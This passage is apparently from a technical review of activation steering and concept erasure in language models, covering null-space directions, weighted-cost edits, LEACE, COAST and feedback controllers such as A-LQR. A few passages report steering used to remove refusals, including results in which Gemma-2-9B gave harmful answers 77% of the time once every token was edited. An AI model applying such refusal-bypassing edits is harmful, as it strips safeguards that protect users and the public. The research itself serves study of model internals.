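The Jacobian depends on the activation, so a direction that has no effect on the output with one prompt can have an effect with another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the results "dormant behavioral changes" and illustrates them with a small network, in which the same edit doesn't change the output while another number in the activation is below 0.75, but flips it when that number is higher. Testing on more prompts helps only if they include ones where the direction has an effect. Goyal and Daumé's adversarial requests may be an example, since they revealed damage that didn't show up on plainly harmful requests.

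A large edit can also move the activation outside the range where the Jacobian is accurate. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, h − 1), as is common in neural networks, and h is 0. The slope there is zero, so the direction is null. Adding 0.5 to h leaves the output at 0, but adding 3 raises it to 2.

An edit that has no effect on the next token can still affect later ones. Each activation supplies a key and a value, the information that a head passes on when it attends to that token. Queries from later tokens can pick up parts of the edited activation that had no bearing on the next token. A Jacobian that ends at the next token's logits does not capture this effect, so an edit must be null for the rest of the answer to be null in the sense of the cost-to-go. The attention equations show that such delayed effects are possible, but not how often they occur or how much harm they cause.

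### Unused but connected

In the two-number example, the input-null direction had a strong effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a direction dormant, meaning that ordinary activations don't vary along it but the model's output would change if they did. They show how an edit can accidentally move activations along a dormant direction and so change the output.

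Their example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then the output y = 2h2 + h3. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input, so the output equals the third number, x.

The edit they study is a patch, which takes an activation's component along some direction and replaces it with the component from another prompt. Take an activation for x = 1, which is (1, 0, 1), and patch it from x = 3, which is (3, 0, 3):

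| Direction of the patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second equally | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Third number only | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |

Neither of the first two patches changes the output, but patching along their combined direction changes it completely. The combined patch takes the difference between the prompts in the first number and writes half of it into the second number, which the output depends on. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network stores x in the first two numbers.

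Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John then hands milk to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". In a feedforward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, the researchers trained a direction to change the model's choice of name. This layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768, so by rank-nullity its output-null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Patching the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. Patching only its output-null part removed 0%, and patching only the rest removed 13.5%. Patching all 3,072 numbers slightly strengthened that preference.

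A direction in the residual stream held up much better. Patching it removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to favor the wrong name on average. Without the direction's null part, patching still removed 127.5%. This is reassuring for steering, which usually edits the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector also can't set the size of an edit along one direction from the activation along another, whereas feedback edits can, and AlphaSteer does so deliberately.

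Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition, and they attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction in the three-number network depends on which coordinates are used, because rotating the axes can make the suspicious direction the one that determines the output.

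The dispute is about what a successful patch shows about the unedited model. An editor who wants to avoid side effects is concerned instead that the edited model may use a pathway that the unedited model didn't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that keeping edits short does not rule this out. A patch along one direction is never longer than the whole difference between the two natural activations, so it can activate a dormant pathway without being unusually large.

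### The null space that sets confidence

Some output-null directions look useless from a model's weights but do have a function. After the last layer, a language model rescales the activation to a standard size (layer normalization), then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that in GPT-2 Small this matrix maps about a dozen of the activation's 768 directions to almost zero. Yet some neurons in the final feedforward step have large weights and write almost exclusively to these directions. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

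Directions that the unembedding matrix ignores can still affect the output through the rescaling in normalization. Suppose an activation has three numbers, where the first two are the logits of two tokens and the unembedding matrix ignores the third. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that normalization just scales every activation to length 5. The activation (4, 3, 0) already has that length, so the logits are 4 and 3, and the first token has a probability of 73%. Adding 12 to the third number increases the length to 13, so normalization multiplies everything by 5/13 and the logits become 1.54 and 1.15. The first token is still more likely, but its probability has fallen to 60%.

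Computing the Jacobian through the normalization would not have revealed this effect. At (4, 3, 0), a tiny step in the third direction is at right angles to the activation, so it leaves the activation's length unchanged to first order. The direction is output-null there by the strict definition, but a long step along it makes the model less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues tested one of these neurons on repeated passages, where GPT-2 Small assigns very high probability to its predicted next token. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average level during the first reading, the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the probability is spread) fell by as much as 70%. The neuron therefore normally makes the predictions less confident, which raises the loss slightly when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. They found similar neurons in models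 from several other families, including Llama 2 7B.

Any steering vector can change the model's confidence somewhat, because a long edit changes the size of the activation. After normalization, a perpendicular edit one fifth as long as the activation shrinks all the other components by about 2%, and one as long as the activation shrinks them by about 29%. Multiple-choice accuracy can miss this change, since the top answer may stay the same while its probability rises or falls. Perplexity on a fixed text is a better check because it depends directly on the probabilities.

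## Why the shortest edit need not be the least harmful

A small step in an output-null direction does not change the output. A step in most other directions does some harm, and the amount depends on the direction. An editor who knew how harmful each direction was could calculate the least harmful edit, which would usually be longer than the shortest one.

### Two ways to close the same gap

Let z be the activation, v the direction that gives the target reading, and b the reading the editor wants. The edit u has to satisfy

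v'(z + u) = b

If g = b − v'z is the gap between the desired reading and the present one, the condition becomes v'u = g.

Movement at right angles to v adds length without changing the reading, so the minimal-norm edit is a multiple of v:

u = gv/(v'v)

Now suppose the editor minimizes harm instead of length. The abilities to protect depend on readings w1'z, w2'z and so on, with importance c1, c2 and so on. An edit changes the first reading by w1'u, and adding up the squared changes gives

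u'Mu = c1(w1'u)² + c2(w2'u)² + …

The sensitivity matrix is therefore M = c1w1w1' + c2w2w2' + …

At the best edit, the slope of the harm, 2Mu, has to point along v. If it pointed anywhere else, a small step at right angles to v could reduce the harm without changing the target reading. So Mu is a multiple of v, and if M has an inverse,

u = gM⁻¹v/(v'M⁻¹v)

Todorov and Jordan's general law has the same form, with M as the price of acting.

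The two edits agree only when v is an eigenvector of M, meaning that M stretches v without turning it. If the model is equally sensitive in all directions, this is true of every v. Otherwise the shortest edit usually does more harm, by a factor of

(v'Mv)(v'M⁻¹v)/(v'v)²

Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about matrices, limits this factor to (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the highest sensitivity divided by the lowest. If κ is 2, the shortest edit is at most 12.5% more harmful than the best one, so measuring M is hardly worth the effort. If κ is 100, the shortest edit can be about 25 times as harmful as the best one.

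In a two-dimensional example, suppose the target depends only on the first coordinate, so its readout vector is (1, 0), and another ability has readout vector w = (1, 1). Let M = ww' + 0.1I, where I is the identity matrix. The 0.1I term adds a small penalty on length in every direction to account for unlisted abilities. The gap is 1.

| Edit | Length | Change in target | Change in other ability | Harm |
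|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| (1, −0.91) | 1.35 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

The edit along M⁻¹v, (1, −0.91), is 35% longer than the shortest edit but does about a sixth as much harm. Its second component does not help the target and serves only to cancel the first component's effect on the other ability. Similarly, someone reaching for a cup with a tray balanced on their forearm has to move their elbow more than the reach alone requires.

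If the other ability also reads (1, 0), every edit that raises the target by 1 changes that ability by 1 too, so choosing a different direction cannot avoid the harm. The shortest edit is then the best one, with a harm of 1.1.

Most pairs of abilities presumably fall in between. Let ρ be the overlap between two reading directions of length 1, measured by their dot product. The shortest edit that raises one reading by 1 and leaves the other alone has length 1/√(1 − ρ²). The length is 1.41 in the example, where ρ is 0.71, and rises to 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) derives the same factor for a linear map that removes one feature and preserves another exactly. Protecting a closely related ability can therefore take a very long edit, which may disturb unlisted abilities or move the activation to where M is no longer accurate.

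Using a mistaken M can also be worse than using none. Suppose the other ability actually reads (1, −1). The edit (1, −0.91) then changes that reading by 1.91, while the shortest edit changes it by only 1. The best argument for the shortest edit is that it limits the worst case when the editor doesn't know which directions matter, because an edit can change any reading of length 1 by at most the edit's own length. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for edits that keep the activation's length fixed.

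### Where the model supplies the matrix

An editor can calculate M exactly at the end of the model, where each token's logit is the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) measure harm by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the edited probabilities are from the original ones. For small edits this is ½u'Mu, where M is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Their method, dual steering, takes small steps along M⁻¹v and recalculates M after each one.

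Suppose the model is continuing "He is my", and the editor wants to shift probability from "father" to "mother" without affecting "friend". Let the token vectors be (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (1, 1) for "friend". A step along (1, 0) raises the scores of "mother" and "friend" equally. If "father" is nine times as likely as "mother", the step that minimizes the divergence is along (1, −0.9). This step raises the score of "friend" a tenth as much as that of "mother", which is just enough to keep the probability of "friend" steady.

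Park and colleagues saw this kind of leakage when they steered verbs in Gemma-3-4B toward the third person, for example from "maintain" to "maintains". Adding the steering vector gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly from one verb form to the other. In their main tests, on this model and on one that matches images to captions, dual steering changed the other probabilities less than adding the vector did at the same target probability.

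The plain edit also sometimes did well, often when the steering vector was a difference in means. In those cases, probability moved within pairs such as "father" and "mother", while the pairs' total stayed about the same. The order of the remaining tokens could still change.

Dual steering also needs a correction much like the 0.1I in the example. When the model is almost certain that the next token is "father" or "uncle", the likely tokens don't differ in gender, so M is close to zero in that direction and has no usable inverse. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to M, which first makes the model less certain and then lets the steering proceed.

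These results are good evidence for the formula, but they come from the last layer, where no later layers transform the activation. For an edit u in a middle layer, the harm is roughly (Ju)'M(Ju), where J is the Jacobian from that layer to the last. The middle layer's sensitivity matrix is therefore J'MJ, which changes with the prompt and still accounts only for effects on the next token.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

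A related problem is concept erasure, which aims to remove a concept such as gender from the activations so that later computation can't use it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class, for example for texts about men and texts about women. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest expected squared change of any edit that equalizes these averages by multiplying the activation by a matrix and adding a constant.

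Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, h1 and h2, which both average zero, and the two classes differ on average only in h1. Suppose also that h1 has variance 2, h2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Setting h1 to zero erases the concept, with an expected squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces h1 with h2, which is uncorrelated with the concept and is here the best linear prediction of h1 from h2. This reduces the expected squared change to the average of (h1 − h2)², which is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

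Earlier methods used the first kind of edit, an orthogonal projection, because it moves each point to the nearest place on the line h1 = 0. But erasure only requires the classes to have the same average, so LEACE can leave points off that line and keep whatever part of h1 is predictable from h2. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a steering direction in the ordinary way is a special case of LEACE, in which the activations average zero and have the same variance in every direction.

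LEACE also minimizes the expected value of u'Mu for every M at once, so it doesn't require choosing which directions matter. This is possible because erasure requires every number in the activation to have zero covariance with the concept, and the best change to one number then doesn't depend on the changes to the others. Steering fixes only a single reading, which leaves thousands of ways to trade one disturbance against another, so no single edit is best for every M.

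The smallest expected change isn't necessarily a harmless one. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of seven models. They measured how badly each model then predicted text, in bits per byte:

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
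| Random directions, same number | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |

SAL, an older erasure method that ignores correlations between features, did more damage than LEACE in all seven models. This suggests that accounting for the correlations helps, although SAL also lacks LEACE's added constant. Some loss is unavoidable, since a model needs grammar to predict text. But predicting from token frequencies alone would give a score of 2.66 on the text used for the Pythia models, and three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE.

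The harm from erasing a concept depends heavily on how important the concept is to the task. Erasing gender from the representations of short biographies lowered a profession classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. An editor who wants to protect a particular ability during erasure has to specify it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes an extension called SPLINCE that protects the ability by also preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label.

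### Weighting the edit by ordinary activations

Nguyen and colleagues apply a weighted cost to steering in the middle of the model. Their method, COAST, uses the second-moment matrix of activations on ordinary text as its sensitivity matrix. They compute it by running 100,000 tokens through the model, scaling each activation h to length 1, and averaging hh'.

COAST first scales the current activation to length 1 and rotates it straight toward the steering direction until the two have a chosen dot product. This step is an existing method called Slerp, and it gives the shortest edit that keeps the activation's length fixed. All the activations with this length and dot product form a smaller sphere, like a circle of latitude on a globe. COAST moves along this sphere in the direction that lowers the weighted cost fastest, then restores the activation's original length.

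Nguyen and colleagues prove that continuous descent from the Slerp position reaches the global minimum of the objective, but in their experiments they took only one step, with M scaled so that its highest sensitivity was 1 and a step size of 0.3. Apart from the adjustments that keep the length and dot product fixed, such a step removes 60% of the displacement in the most sensitive direction and 0.6% in a direction with a hundredth of that sensitivity. The resulting edit therefore stays close to Slerp unless many directions are nearly as sensitive as the top one.

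Both methods also changed many tokens only slightly. They multiplied the chosen dot product by the size of the token's existing dot product with the steering direction, so a token nearly at right angles to that direction hardly moved. Under this rule, steering can weaken or reverse a token's alignment with the steering direction but can't increase it.

It is therefore not surprising that the two methods performed almost identically. Nguyen and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks of 100 questions each and averaged over a range of steering strengths:

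| Model | Slerp accuracy | COAST accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95% | 65.70% | −0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10% | 60.43% | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% | −0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88% | 72.17% | +0.29 |

Steering success, measured by how often the model complied with requests it would normally refuse, was also similar, differing by −0.7 to +2.1 points. COAST did score higher on the math problems in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. Weighting may help more with reasoning than with multiple-choice questions, but this is only a hint because it rests on one small test out of six.

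Nguyen and colleagues also report accuracy up to 20 points higher than with plain vector addition at the same level of steering success. This difference is much larger, but it can't show that the weighting works, because COAST also differs from plain addition in other ways, including its fixed length and gentler targets, which Slerp shares.

The paper's evidence for the cost function itself is a correlation between weighted damage and accuracy, which was stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B. But the data combine plain addition and COAST at many strengths. Stronger edits are longer, have higher weighted damage and reduce accuracy more, so length alone might predict accuracy just as well. Separating the effect of weighting from that of length requires comparing edits of equal length and equal target effect.

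Luo and colleagues made nearly that comparison with SKOP, their method for protecting attention, and found a large difference in ability. Their matrix measures sensitivity by recording how an edit shifts attention, while COAST's records where activations usually lie, which is a guess at sensitivity.

### When keeping the length fixed does harm

COAST and Slerp keep the activation's length fixed partly because researchers suspect that concepts depend on its direction alone. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this by training linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On movie-review sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier was 92.5% accurate with the original activations, 92.4% with all activations scaled to the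 same length, and 53.4% with only the lengths, where guessing would give about 50%. Results for the other models and datasets were similar.

So an activation's length carries little information about the concept, but it matters for everything else. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation until its cosine with the steering direction reached a chosen value, then multiplied its length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The table shows how many times higher perplexity on Wikipedia text became. The edit lengths are calculated for an activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction, and are given as fractions of its original length.

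| Final length | Edit length, cosine 0.5 | Perplexity, cosine 0.5 | Edit length, cosine 0.7 | Perplexity, cosine 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | × 9.8 | 0.72 | × 262.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | × 8.0 | 0.76 | × 151.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | × 6.9 | 0.80 | × 107.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | × 6.2 | 0.85 | × 83.5 |

In both cases the longer edit did less damage and had a slightly stronger target effect. At a cosine of 0.1 the order reversed, but the differences were tiny (1.10 at the original length and 1.12 at the longest). An 80-fold rise in perplexity makes a model useless, so the results at 0.7 matter mainly because they make the pattern easy to see.

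Geometry may be part of the reason. Rotating an activation to a cosine of 0.7 at fixed length shrinks the part perpendicular to the steering direction by about 29%. Plain addition can reach the same cosine without shrinking anything, although the edit is longer still, at 0.98. Aparin and Gaintseva found that, at high strengths, plain addition usually gave much lower perplexity than the fixed-length edit and often kept more of the model's MMLU accuracy.

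One suggested explanation is that, at fixed length, the concept leaves too little room for other information. But lengthening the activation scales the concept and everything else equally, so their shares don't change. Another possibility is that a longer activation dilutes any disruption the edit may have caused in the later layers' outputs. These layers typically rescale their input before processing it, so at first their outputs are much the same whatever the activation's length, and they change a longer activation proportionally less.

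### Is a direction with high variance important or free?

COAST penalizes edits more heavily along directions where activations have large components. Another family of methods is designed to keep activations typical, which leads to nearly the opposite rule.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behavior. They then add as much of the steering vector as they can while keeping the activation within the range that covers 95% of those examples. They define this range by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations. A move of three units is one standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but ten where it is 0.3. An edit of a given length therefore uses up more of the allowed distance in a low-variance direction.

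Movement researchers use a similar rule when they take high variance as a sign that a direction is free.

To see how much these rules differ, suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero, the first with variance 9 and the second with variance 1. The target reading is their sum, and an edit has to raise it by 10. The first cost in the table uses the covariance matrix as M, and the second uses its inverse.

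| Edit | Length | Cost if high variance is costly | Cost if low variance is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 250 | 27.8 |
| (1, 9) | 9.1 | 90 | 81.1 |
| (9, 1) | 9.1 | 730 | 10 |

COAST's rule ranks (1, 9) first, although this edit moves the second number nine standard deviations from its average. The Mahalanobis rule ranks (9, 1) first, which moves the first number three standard deviations and the second number one. Each rule ranks the other's first choice last of the three. The shortest edit, (5, 5), comes second under both, so it is a reasonable compromise for someone who doesn't know which rule is right.

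COAST's matrix also includes the average activation, so it doesn't measure variance alone. If a cloud of activations has variance 1 along both axes but is centered at (10, 0), its second moment is 101 along the first axis and 1 along the second. COAST would then penalize a step along the first axis about a hundred times as much as an equal step along the second, even though the activations vary equally along both.

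The experiments by Vogels and colleagues don't settle the matter. Their method changes the strength of a steering vector but never its direction. They also calculate distance only in the highest-variance directions that together cover 40% of the total variance. The method therefore doesn't protect the lowest-variance directions, which are the most sensitive under the Mahalanobis rule. They found that keeping much more of the variance made the results worse, because distances become unreliable when there are many dimensions and few examples.

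In all six models, their method steered open-ended writing more strongly on average than a fixed vector at strength 1, but the text also had higher average perplexity. Because the two methods steered by different amounts, this doesn't show which does less harm for the same effect. The limit does seem to prevent the worst failures. On requests that tested refusal, another method that also adjusts its strength raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity to 27.5, compared with 5.4 for theirs.

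The rules may disagree because variance has different causes in the two systems. An arm's movements vary partly because of uncorrected noise, which a forward pass doesn't have. A language model's activations vary because its inputs differ in subject, language, grammar and other features the model tracks. A high-variance direction in a model is therefore likely to carry information that later layers use, so the opposite of the conclusion that suits the arm could be right for the model. This is an inference from how the two systems work, and neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Vogels and colleagues test it. Even in the brain, high variance doesn't always go with irrelevance, since the monkeys' neural activity in Hennig and colleagues' cursor experiment didn't vary more in dimensions that had stopped mattering.

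Low variance doesn't show that a direction is safe either, because the direction may be dormant, meaning that it is inactive on ordinary inputs but can change the output when an edit activates it. Harm depends on how much the later layers amplify a step. Minimizing length makes sense if they amplify all directions equally, COAST if they amplify high-variance directions most, and the Mahalanobis rule if they amplify low-variance directions most. The Jacobian of the later layers gives the actual amplification for small steps, so an editor could measure it instead of inferring it from variance.

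One experiment compares directions at equal length and equal alignment with the target. Aparin and Gaintseva began with the fixed-length edit, then rotated the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, both ways along various directions. Perplexity rose by 15% and 21% for random directions, 43% and 32% for high-variance directions, and 20% and 23% for steering directions from other datasets. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is mostly a mixture of low-variance ones, so the random steps took the activation further from typical text, by Mahalanobis distance, than the high-variance steps did, yet they did less harm. This favors COAST's rule over the other two, although the comparison used only two high-variance and two random directions, and the gap was much smaller at half the rotation.

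The same experiment also gives some support to the shortest edit. In almost every case, perplexity was lowest with no extra rotation. If the best edit lay in a very different direction, one might expect some of these rotations to have lowered perplexity. But activations have thousands of dimensions, so testing a few directions can easily miss the one that would reduce the harm, and Aparin and Gaintseva did not test the direction M⁻¹v.

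## Edits that respond to the current activation

According to Prediction 3, an edit that measures the activation first should do less harm than a fixed edit with the same target effect. Researchers have now built several kinds of these feedback edits. A-LQR, the controller by Skifstad and colleagues, is the closest to the theory of movement.

### How A-LQR works

The name is short for Activation-LQR, after the linear quadratic regulator. Most of the work happens before the model receives a prompt.

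The regulator needs linear dynamics, so Skifstad and colleagues replace each layer with a linear approximation. They average the activations from examples of the desired behavior and compute the layer's Jacobian, A, at that average.

They compute A once per layer and reuse it for every prompt, which works only if the Jacobian varies little between prompts. To check this, they sampled 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the most strongly amplified directions matched. Jacobians from unrelated prompts scored up to about 0.8 in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. Even prompts on a single subject scored only around 0.5 in the middle layers, where many steering methods make their edits.

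The controller also needs a target. At each layer, the difference-in-means vector has some length μ, and v is the same vector scaled to length 1. The desired reading is

β* = λμ

where λ sets the strength and μ adjusts for the fact that activations grow from layer to layer. The formula ignores where the readings of ordinary examples lie. If toxic prompts had an average reading of 10 and benign ones 12, μ would be 2, and λ = 1 would set a target of 2, on the far side of the toxic prompts. Since the method does reduce toxicity, real readings are presumably close enough to zero to avoid this, but λ is harder to interpret than it looks.

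Next, the Riccati recursion works out how strongly to correct a deviation at each layer. It starts at the last layer and moves backward, because the cost of a deviation depends on what later layers and later edits will do to it. The matrix S describes the cost-to-go, so a deviation δ will eventually cost δ'Sδ. At the end, S equals the final cost matrix Q_T. For each earlier layer,

K = (S at the next layer + R)⁻¹(S at the next layer)A

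S = Q + A'(S at the next layer)(A − K)

The second line is the rule that Todorov and Jordan's linear problems follow, with K in place of L.

Suppose the activation is a single number and each of the last two layers doubles any deviation. Let R and the final cost both be 1, with no other cost along the way. At the last layer, K is 2/(1 + 1) = 1 and S is 2 × 1 × (2 − 1) = 2. One layer earlier, K is 4/(2 + 1) = 1.33 and S is 2 × 2 × (2 − 1.33) = 2.67. The total cost for a deviation of 1 entering these two layers is therefore 2.67. If the controller acted only at the last layer, the deviation would grow to 4 and the controller would remove 2 of it, for a total cost of 8.

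If the layers halved deviations instead, K would be 0.25 at the last layer and 0.06 at the one before. The controller would mostly leave the deviation to fade without correction. This case is relevant if models undo part of an edit on their own.

When the model runs, the controller only has to measure the reading and apply the stored result:

u = (β* − v'z)Kv

It does this at every layer, but only for the last token. On Llama-3-8B, the extra arithmetic slowed generation from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

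### One reading, but every direction in the cost

The edit responds only to error along v, which is the form that the minimal intervention principle predicts.

Skifstad and colleagues' controller ignores the other directions because of how they define a deviation. They take the target activation to be z + (β* − v'z)v, the nearest point with the desired reading, so every other coordinate is on target by definition, whatever its value. In the theory, an ideal controller instead ignores a deviation because the cost-to-go is flat in that direction. Skifstad and colleagues set the final cost to Q_T = q_T I, where I is the identity matrix, which penalizes deviations equally in every direction. (For the earlier layers, they report only how large Q is.)

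This choice of cost affects the edit. Take the layer from an earlier example, which keeps x and adds half of x to y. Suppose it is the last layer, x is the target reading both before and after it, the gap is 1, and q_T and R are both 1:

| What the final cost penalizes | Edit to (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Every direction | (0.5, 0.25) |
| The target reading only | (0.5, 0) |

Both edits raise x by 0.5. The controller adds an extra 0.25 to y, which does not help reach the target. It treats y as too low because an activation with the right x before the layer would also have had a higher y after the layer.

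A controller whose only task is the target reading would leave y alone. Writing to y might still be wise, because it keeps x and y in the combination the layer would have produced, and the monkeys' neural activity in the cursor experiment was coupled in a similar way. Skifstad and colleagues do not compare the harm from writing to y with the harm from leaving it alone. Their results therefore test feedback on one reading, but they are only weak evidence about whether a controller should ignore the other directions.

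The controller can also track more than one reading. With separate targets for football and church, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of stories about football from 14% to 90% and the share about church from 2% to 62%. The same method could presumably hold a protected ability's reading steady, if that ability had its own direction.

### What A-LQR gained and lost

To test toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 prompts five times each. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic continuations, MMLU accuracy, and the perplexity of the output as measured by another model. ActAdd is the method of Turner and colleagues. S-PID uses the same reading and target as A-LQR but doesn't plan ahead with Jacobians.

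| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16 / 54.5 / 8.95 | 5.14 / 66.0 / 6.74 | 3.26 / 79.4 / 8.30 |
| ActAdd (fixed) | 1.10 / 35.8 / 11.42 | 0.56 / 47.8 / 12.56 | 0.16 / 61.2 / 10.81 |
| Mean-AcT (fixed) | 0.50 / 54.6 / 8.70 | 0.72 / 66.1 / 7.92 | 3.64 / 78.5 / 10.03 |
| S-PID (feedback) | 0.80 / 53.2 / 11.68 | 0.66 / 65.8 / 8.10 | 0.60 / 78.6 / 8.17 |
| A-LQR (feedback) | 0.18 / 53.6 / 12.26 | 0.12 / 67.1 / 8.35 | 0.12 / 78.5 / 9.01 |

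A-LQR had the lowest toxicity in all three models, and its changes in MMLU were within the margin of error. But it raised perplexity by 37% on Gemma-2-2B and from 8.96 to 22.35 on Qwen-2.5-3B.

On Llama-3-8B, the feedback method A-LQR beat ActAdd on all three measures. Like ActAdd, Mean-AcT adds a fixed vector, but it kept MMLU intact, so most of ActAdd's damage can't be due to its vector being fixed. The main difference between Mean-AcT and ActAdd is that Mean-AcT computes each layer's vector after applying the edits to earlier layers.

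Steering for truthfulness lowered MMLU accuracy more. The first number in each cell is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, and the second is MMLU accuracy. ODESteer also adjusts to the current activation without planning ahead.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 / 51.9 | 46.2 / 64.7 | 53.2 / 78.8 | 55.3 / 82.8 |
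| ActAdd | 59.0 / 35.3 | 59.1 / 46.6 | 55.9 / 61.0 | not tested |
| ODESteer | 63.5 / 52.9 | 62.4 / 59.6 | 71.6 / 78.1 | not tested |
| S-PID | 58.3 / 50.8 | 63.0 / 64.4 | 61.5 / 75.9 | 78.5 / 79.2 |
| A-LQR | 67.8 / 48.8 | 63.6 / 65.0 | 76.3 / 71.7 | 84.7 / 75.4 |

A-LQR again had the strongest effect on the target behavior, but it lowered MMLU by 7.1 points on the 14B model and 7.4 on the 32B model. On the 14B model, ODESteer achieved most of A-LQR's gain in truthfulness and lowered MMLU by less than a point. The truthfulness gains may be smaller on new questions, because the steering directions came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which shares its questions with the open-ended version used in the test.

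The tuning makes all these numbers hard to compare. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method for the best score on the target measure and on diversity, and they describe MMLU and perplexity as "blind" checks. Perplexity was not entirely blind, since they also report choosing the lowest toxicity that kept perplexity within an acceptable margin. Tuning for the target pushes each method toward its largest effect on the target, and that effect differs between methods. ActAdd at half the strength might have removed less toxicity and kept far more of the model's accuracy.

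A separate experiment varied λ on highly toxic prompts. On Llama-3-8B, S-PID left 2.7% of continuations toxic at λ = 1, and A-LQR needed a λ between 2 and 2.5 to match it. Skifstad and colleagues conclude that A-LQR's planning helps most at high λ, where S-PID's text becomes incoherent, but this compares the methods at the same λ even though their effects differ. In a rough comparison at similar toxicity, A-LQR kept slightly more diversity on Llama-3-8B (Dist-2 of 0.55 at 1.3% toxic, compared with 0.54 at 2.7%), and S-PID kept slightly more on Gemma-2-2B (0.58 at 0.4%, compared with 0.56 at 1.0%).

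Diversity is a poor measure of harm here, though, because gibberish also scores high on it. In the main toxicity test on Qwen-2.5-3B, S-PID raised Dist-2 from 0.67 to 0.84 while perplexity rose from 9 to 376. A-LQR never failed that badly, so planning ahead seems to make feedback more reliable, at least on small models.

Feedback also corrects only the quantity it measures. When Skifstad's team steered Gemma-2-9B away from refusing harmful requests, refusals fell from 100% to zero, but the model gave harmful answers only 14% of the time. Usually it neither refused nor complied. Applying the same feedback rule to every token instead of only the last raised the rate of harmful answers to 77%, so which tokens are edited can matter more than which controller is used.

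### PID steering

Most industrial controllers are simpler than a linear quadratic regulator. A PID controller adds three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the accumulated past error (the integral), and one to how fast the error is changing (the derivative). Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this to steering, with layers in place of time:

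edit at layer k = K_p r(k) + K_i (sum of r over earlier layers) + K_d (r(k) − r(k − 1))

Here r(k) is the difference in means at layer k. With only the proportional term, the formula reduces to an ordinary steering vector.

The integral term corrects an error that keeps returning. Suppose each edit closes half the gap and the layers then widen it by 1. A gap of 2 closes to 1, then widens to 2 again. The integral keeps growing until the edit is strong enough to close the gap. It tends to overshoot, and the derivative term dampens the overshoot. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues saw this pattern in a randomly initialized network of 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B.

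Despite the name, this is not feedback in the sense of Prediction 3. The error r(k) is an average over training prompts. In one version, the researchers recompute it after applying the edits to earlier layers, so the method responds to its own effects, but only during preparation. When the model runs, every prompt gets the same edit, which is why Skifstad and colleagues call the method effectively open-loop.

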